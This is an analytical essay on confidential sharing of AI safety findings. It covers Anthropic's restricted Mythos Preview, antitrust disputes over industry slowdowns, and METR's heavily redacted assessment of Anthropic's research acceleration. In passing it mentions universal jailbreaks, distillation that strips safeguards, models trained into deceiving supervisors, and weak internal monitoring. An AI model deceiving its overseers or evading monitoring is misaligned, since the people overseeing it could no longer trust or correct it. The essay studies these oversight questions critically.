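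Before publishing, the researchers spent most of a year working privately with the makers of the screening software to fix it. The repaired software caught all but a few percent of the designs that seemed most likely to work. *Science* then published the finding and the general method, while the most sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva. Researchers who want this material must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. Experts review each application, and successful applicants must accept conditions on using and sharing the material. The conditions are stricter for more dangerous material, and IBBIS can relax them if the danger passes.

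This arrangement avoided the main mistake in the botulinum case, where Stephen Arnon's team kept the bacterial strain from the people who could test a treatment. Choosing whom to tell was also unusually easy, because a few groups write screening software that many DNA companies can use. Telling a handful of recipients could therefore protect a large part of the industry. The same circle has kept working together. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from two DNA manufacturers, several developers of screening tools, an industry association and IBBIS itself.

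Sharing only within a close circle has drawbacks. Someone who wants to challenge the published results may need data from an organisation whose staff work with the researchers. The repair also doesn't affect DNA manufacturers that don't screen their orders, which a criminal would prefer to use. Nobody can tell how much harm the private repair prevented, because it is unknown whether an attacker would have tried the method. Still, the months of secrecy had a clear purpose and ended in publication, so outsiders can at least judge whether that purpose was reasonable.

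### A model for chosen defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic tried trusted sharing with a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Forum's director told Congress that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of hacking skill (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain software many other people depend on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

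The model found serious flaws in programs that people had been checking for years. One had survived for more than two decades in OpenBSD, the security-focused operating system where researchers had found that old flaws were slowly running out. OpenBSD's developers fixed it. When a company like Microsoft fixes a flaw, its customers are protected once they install the update, even if they have never heard of Mythos. Many more people may therefore have benefited from the model than had access to it.

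The arrangement helped less with weaknesses that no software company can repair. A small water utility may have an old machine that it cannot update, or a network set up badly ten years ago. To find such problems, the utility needs to run a good model on its own systems and have somebody who understands the results. Meserole told Congress that small operators in water, energy, health care and local government were especially at risk. Skilled attackers used to ignore many of them because the reward did not justify the effort, but that protection disappears when a model does most of the attacker's work. Glasswing and a similar OpenAI programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, aim to support critical infrastructure, but an operator with no security staff would struggle to use either.

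Glasswing's head start was also short. Anthropic published its safety report on Mythos Preview on 7 April, and on 30 April AISI published its assessment of GPT-5.5, the slightly weaker model that OpenAI released to the public. Suppose defenders need three months on average to find and repair a given flaw, and each has the same chance of finishing on any day. In 23 days, the share that finish is

1 − e^(−23/91) ≈ 22%.

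The real head start was longer against attackers who could not get past OpenAI's safeguards. But Anthropic could not extend it by choosing recipients more carefully, because it ended when a competitor released a similar model.

A company that shares a model also risks letting others copy the model's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Meserole warned that this can copy the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards, and that if somebody then releases the copy openly, criminals can use it freely. Someone with access to a restricted model could attempt distillation without stealing any files. Anthropic could watch for suspicious use more easily among a few dozen organisations than among millions of customers, which is a good reason to start with a small group.

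### When competitors agree to slow down

The Forum's agreement covers facts about models, but in September 2026 some of the same companies began to discuss how fast to develop AI, a much more ambitious subject. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the most advanced work so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day, as did Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

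Three days later OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. He compared this to airlines helping one another with safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). One result was a plan for a standards body. AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Hassabis, who wanted a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokers regulate themselves.

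The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that this plan stalled when a draft presidential order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They then went ahead without the government, hoping to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and approving outside auditors. It had no announced powers to punish members that ignored those standards.

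Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree not to compete, could be an obstacle. On 18 September four paying subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all such subscribers in the United States. They argued that companies that agree to improve their products more slowly give customers less for their money. They objected to private companies making that decision among themselves, but not to the companies asking for regulation or even for an exemption from antitrust law. Their lawyer also said that self-serving agreements between the most powerful companies would make AI more dangerous.

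The companies mainly argue that no developer wants to slow down alone while others pass it. Amodei thought the government should at least permit these conversations, with a narrow waiver for certain safety topics. OpenAI supported the cooperation but thought the companies could start without a waiver. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported an effort to add an antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill.

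Opponents suspected the companies wanted protection from competition. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Expensive rules are easier for large companies to follow than for new ones, and an exemption would let the large companies plan together. The administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*) called the request a ruse, though they accepted that safety talks could go ahead under a suitable structure.

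Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption but thought government guidance would help. Two experts suggested that companies use an existing process to ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a particular plan. One of them pointed out that industries have often used safety to justify standards that suppressed competition. A third expert preferred guidance to an exemption because guidance is easier to change or withdraw than a law. The same expert cited a Supreme Court case in which engineers unsuccessfully defended a ban on competitive bidding as a safety measure, and doubted that courts are allowed to weigh safety against a loss of competition.

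Much of this dispute has little to do with sharing flaws. A company that repairs a jailbreak after a competitor's warning still competes as hard as before, and its customers get a better product. An agreement to delay new models limits competition directly, whatever its purpose. The difficult cases are in between, especially the Forum's category of dangerous capabilities. A warning that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks helps other developers prepare, but it also shows them how far ahead their competitor is. They could use that information to match each other's pace without discussing it. Guidance could permit companies to describe the danger and the tests that revealed it, while forbidding them to discuss release dates, prices or training plans.

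Before September, Meserole had already asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export law. The uncertainty probably deters cautious lawyers more than it deters executives, who announced their cooperation without waiting for that guidance.

### How many people can keep a secret

Each additional recipient is another possible source of a leak. If every recipient independently has a 2% chance a year of leaking, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients over t years is 1 − 0.98^(nt). The 2% is invented, but the pattern holds for other values:

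| Recipients | Chance of a leak in two months | Chance of a leak in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 11% |
| 50 | 15% | 64% |
| 200 | 49% | 98% |

Six companies could probably keep a flaw secret until they had repaired it, but two hundred organisations could not keep anything secret for a year. Sharing with a large group therefore suits findings that somebody can act on quickly, but not a biological method that may stay dangerous for decades. The arithmetic also underestimates the risk of leaks from large companies, because it counts each one as a single recipient when thousands of people may work there. Word of the PHP flaws, for example, got out before the fixes were released.

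The same arithmetic can help decide whom to include. In the invented example of the software flaw, the public could do at most $2 million of harm during a two-month repair. Each additional recipient raises the chance of a leak in that time by about a third of a percentage point, which adds at most $6,700 in expected harm. It makes sense to tell anyone whose early knowledge would prevent more harm than that. This clearly includes a company that maintains the flawed program, but not a hospital that can only wait for the update, because knowing how the attack works would not help the hospital.

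A hospital could disconnect a vulnerable machine if somebody told it which machine and for how long, without explaining the flaw. Instructions are enough for people who can only avoid a problem, so a group can limit the technique to those who need it to make repairs. If the group sends everyone the same report, it will either reveal too much or leave too many people out.

### Who gets left out

Besides preventing leaks, the members of a trusted group have competitive reasons to keep it small. Companies that hear first about a jailbreak that works on every model gain an advantage, because they can make their products safer than those of competitors that haven't heard about it. Members can always exclude a newcomer by saying it is not trustworthy enough, and the newcomer cannot see what information it is missing.

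SpaceXAI, which left Barton-Cooper's report of a universal jailbreak unanswered for ten months, was not one of the Forum's six members in mid-2026. The users of a developer with poor habits are the ones who most need the fix, even if excluding that developer may seem sensible. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers and presumably reaching smaller ones later.

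The planned standards body raises a similar concern. According to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, the body's first round of assessments was not expected to cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models. These developers might have to meet its standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that they would then face rules their competitors had written without them.

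Excluding the developers of open-weight models matters more for some findings than for others. They can do little about a jailbreak once a model is released, because anyone with the weights can remove its safeguards. They could do much more if they learned that a common training method makes models deceive the people supervising them, because they could change the method before training the next model. Yet the Forum's agreement covers the jailbreak more clearly than the training problem.

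Sharing with foreign developers is harder still, because export law may treat a private technical explanation as an export, as it did with the bird-flu papers. American companies may also refuse to help Chinese competitors even where the law allows it. Refusing is reasonable when a finding would mainly improve a rival's products or help its government attack networks, but much less so when a warning would prevent an accident. An AI system that escapes its developer's control in one country can do damage in all of them.

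Academic researchers are easy to overlook because they do not sell a model that needs repairing, but they may see a solution that the owners of a problem have missed, as two academics did with the fingerprint checks at American borders. IBBIS is less likely to overlook them than the Forum or Glasswing are, because researchers can apply without waiting to be chosen. Applications take time to review and some applicants may lie, but a developer could limit both problems by publicly describing a finding in general terms and giving the details only to people who show they can use them.

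## Who can check safety claims when the evidence is secret?

Developers share flaws with one another to get them fixed, but a safety claim needs to be checked by someone who sells no competing model and is free to say that the developer is wrong. METR, the evaluator that criticised developers for testing their models too late, has made the best-documented attempt at such a check. In the autumn of 2026 it measured how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, but it had to publish its answer without most of the evidence.

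### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

If a company's models help build better models, it may progress faster than others can prepare. METR studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic even showed them forecasts for a future model, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

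The data covered models that Anthropic had never released and included the date when most employees first got access to each one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that this date is useful because a model can already be helping to build its successor while outsiders still think its predecessor is the latest.

Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on the company's own scores and staff. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capability, before METR had reached a conclusion.

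METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A task is well specified if its goal is clear and somebody can grade the result, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests. The team was not unanimous, and said a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Most of the evidence it could publish came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

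| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The team's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which is nearly three times the old speed. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the published scores don't rule out either extreme. METR's confidence in a figure near two depends partly on evidence that readers cannot see.

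The cause of the acceleration is even harder to check. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed substantially in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

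METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published without key intermediate measures, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, all of which Anthropic had removed. The evaluators say this material was a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. They add that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so even the full text might not settle the argument.

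Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the number to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers are working. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not see the unredacted report. New methods come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, making discoveries s times as fast takes s² times as much labour. After adjusting for other factors, such as ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra suggests that AI may be speeding up researchers about tenfold. Without those adjustments, squaring the ends of METR's range gives a speedup of anywhere from 1.7 to 9 times. Outsiders can follow the reasoning and still not know which end of that range is closer to the truth.

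### What METR could say about the cuts

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR disclosed both and added a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore at least know that the published case is incomplete. Earlier arrangements gave less protection. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Any company could drop out without the public learning of it, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. To preserve its relationships with the companies, METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its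 main assessment. As late as October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were working on *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, although Anthropic removed nothing.

Even under the better terms, METR could say that a redaction mattered but could not show readers that it was necessary. It reported Anthropic's reason, that the details could accelerate other developers, without endorsing it. METR acknowledged that companies might deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. This gives it a motive to complain less than it should, which makes the complaint it did publish more credible.

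### Two versions of one report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what access to a private version can reveal. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but that the company did not believe its research was moving twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

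METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

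Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the speed of progress. The public wording was not false, since 1.97 is less than two, but it would have led readers to think the company was safely below the threshold, when the private version suggested it might be at it. The admission of doubt left out of the public version contained no training method that a rival could copy. The fear of accelerating competitors may justify hiding how Anthropic speeds up its research, but it hardly justifies sounding more certain in public about the size of the speedup.

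In early November, Anthropic told investors it might imminently meet the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings meant the company already had. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment came out, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The timing doesn't prove that the assessment changed Anthropic's mind, but the company now had to describe its progress to people who could compare its account with someone else's.

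Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed another part of the August report and tentatively agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low. But after seeing examples that appeared only in the private version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Evaluators do not always check whether a company was right to leave evidence out. Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public could not see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that it did not consider whether excluding this material was appropriate. Still, METR (2026) concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey's sample was small, for instance, and METR had previously found that people answer such questions unreliably.

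Readers who can't see the evidence have to take some claims on trust. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the August report mildly reassuring because Anthropic had volunteered so many of its own mistakes, as long as it was not silently leaving out the worst ones.

### Parliament asks for the full text

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. He gave the company a week to supply it or justify each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

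Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026) wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing. White added that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

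Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter with the same title. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that a committee could still see it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. As of 5 December, that deadline has not passed.

Anthropic's best argument is that this would be unusually dangerous to leak. A developer can block a leaked jailbreak, but it can't undo a leak that shows rivals how to speed up AI research. If METR is right about the pace, a leak would help other developers go faster just when Anthropic's own chief executive is asking the industry to slow down. Eleven MPs sit on the committee, and with nine staff that makes 20 people. At the invented leak rate of 2% a year for each person, the chance of a leak within a year would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. A confidentiality agreement would offer limited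 protection, because nobody can sue MPs for what they say in Parliament. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained and published internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. Agreeing to this request would also make it harder for Anthropic to refuse legislators in other countries.

Byrne can answer that Anthropic has already let outsiders see the evidence. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with the company and declined an offer, although a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It is odd for a private company to choose which outsiders may examine a risk to the public and exclude the public's elected representatives. Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that developers put competition ahead of safety. White's letter gives him some support, because it cites both commercial sensitivity and the danger of accelerating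 others, and readers cannot tell which reason applies to which passages.

White's reasons are much stronger against publication than against every form of confidential access. Most of the danger comes from giving the committee its own copy, which it does not need. Two or three members and a technical adviser could read the report in a room, take no notes away, and tell their colleagues whether the cuts seemed justified. At the same invented rate, four readers would have about an 8% chance of leaking something in a year. They could leak only what they remembered, which would be less useful to a rival engineer than the original charts. But without a good adviser, the members would learn little that METR has not already said.

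Legislators could require disclosure. Mowshowitz accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but he backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### What the law lets developers remove

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

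The law does not require developers to send that full text to anyone unprompted. An investigator could demand it later, and developers must keep it, so they cannot legally destroy awkward evidence. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models internally. The state can withhold these summaries from public-records requests. But they have the same weakness as the public version of the August report, because the company chooses the words.

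New York's legislature at first went further. The RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see a developer's safety protocol on request, redacted only where federal law required it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that rewrote it largely on California's model and created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The act takes effect in January 2027.

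The European Union most clearly separates what the public can see from what the regulator can see. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers that sign give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, without redactions unless national security law requires some. They are allowed to publish only summaries of these documents, and to leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The code is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. The model report is due by the time a developer puts a model on the European market, which could be too late for a model that only the developer's staff use.

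None of these rules required Anthropic to publish the evidence behind METR's assessment, because the assessment was voluntary. The European approach comes closest to what Byrne wants, since it lets companies cite commercial secrecy to withhold information from competitors but not from the state.

### Who should do the checking?

Four kinds of outsider could check a secret claim, and each would notice different problems:

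| Who checks | What they can detect | What they could easily miss | Whom the public must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators working inside the company | Public claims that do not match internal evidence | Evidence that nobody shows them | The evaluators, who depend on the company for access |
| Government institutes | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in models they can test | How the company uses its models internally | Officials, who may also want to attract AI companies |
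| Legislators with confidential access | Redactions that protect a company's reputation | Mistakes in technical measurements | Politicians and their advisers |
| Auditors | Broken promises and missing records | Dangers that the audit standard does not cover | The auditor, whom the company usually pays |

Anthropic prefers the first of these. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety and wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. It has begun to give a METR team access like that of its own employees. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people are working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but in *OpenAI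 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks this falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators access like an employee's.

METR has taken some care over its independence. It runs on donations, discloses conflicts of interest that it cannot remove, and took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it accepted free use of the company's models. But METR says its confidentiality rules bar staff from using private information to comment on a developer outside official reports. An employee who disagreed with a published conclusion therefore could not easily explain why.

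Thieves also target evaluators. METR (2026) described two near misses that spring. Attackers stole a key that gave them free use of public models, and two months later somebody tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody got anything sensitive in either incident. But as it collects secrets from several developers, it becomes a more attractive target than any one file would make it.

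More evaluators will not help much if they all see the same files. As an invented example, suppose a company has made a false claim and shows evaluators the revealing evidence half the time. An evaluator who sees this evidence spots the problem 80% of the time, so one evaluator catches the false claim 40% of the time. A second who reads the same files raises that only to 48%, because neither can find what the company withheld. If the second evaluator obtains evidence independently, the figure rises to 64%. Giving evaluators the right to choose the files may therefore help more than adding another evaluator.

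Government institutes have an advantage here because they can run their own tests. AISI could check for itself OpenAI's claim that its Astra models could break into a well-defended network. But nobody can measure the pace of a company's research by testing one finished model, and the British institute needs developers' cooperation to get access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. METR's estimate is hard to repeat, because a second team would need the same private data and might still interpret it differently.

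An audit is better suited to narrower claims. METR asked how fast research was moving, which took a good deal of judgment to answer. An auditor could instead check whether Anthropic completed the reviews its safety policy requires before staff use a new model, and how it actually divides its computing power. Those questions have definite answers in the company's records, but the audit would have to be compulsory, or the company could drop it halfway through if it became inconvenient.

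Legislators are badly placed to repeat METR's analysis, but they can ask why Anthropic told the public "not yet" when it privately thought "plausibly". They could also press for an end date for the redactions, which protect research methods that rivals are likely to match eventually, and perhaps sooner if progress really has doubled in speed. Anthropic could promise to release the full report after, say, two years and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it now. This is a short code that anyone can compute from the file, and changing a single word of the report would change the code. Readers could then confirm that the released text was the one METR wrote. They would still have to take METR's word for two years, and most of the decisions that depend on it will be made in that time.
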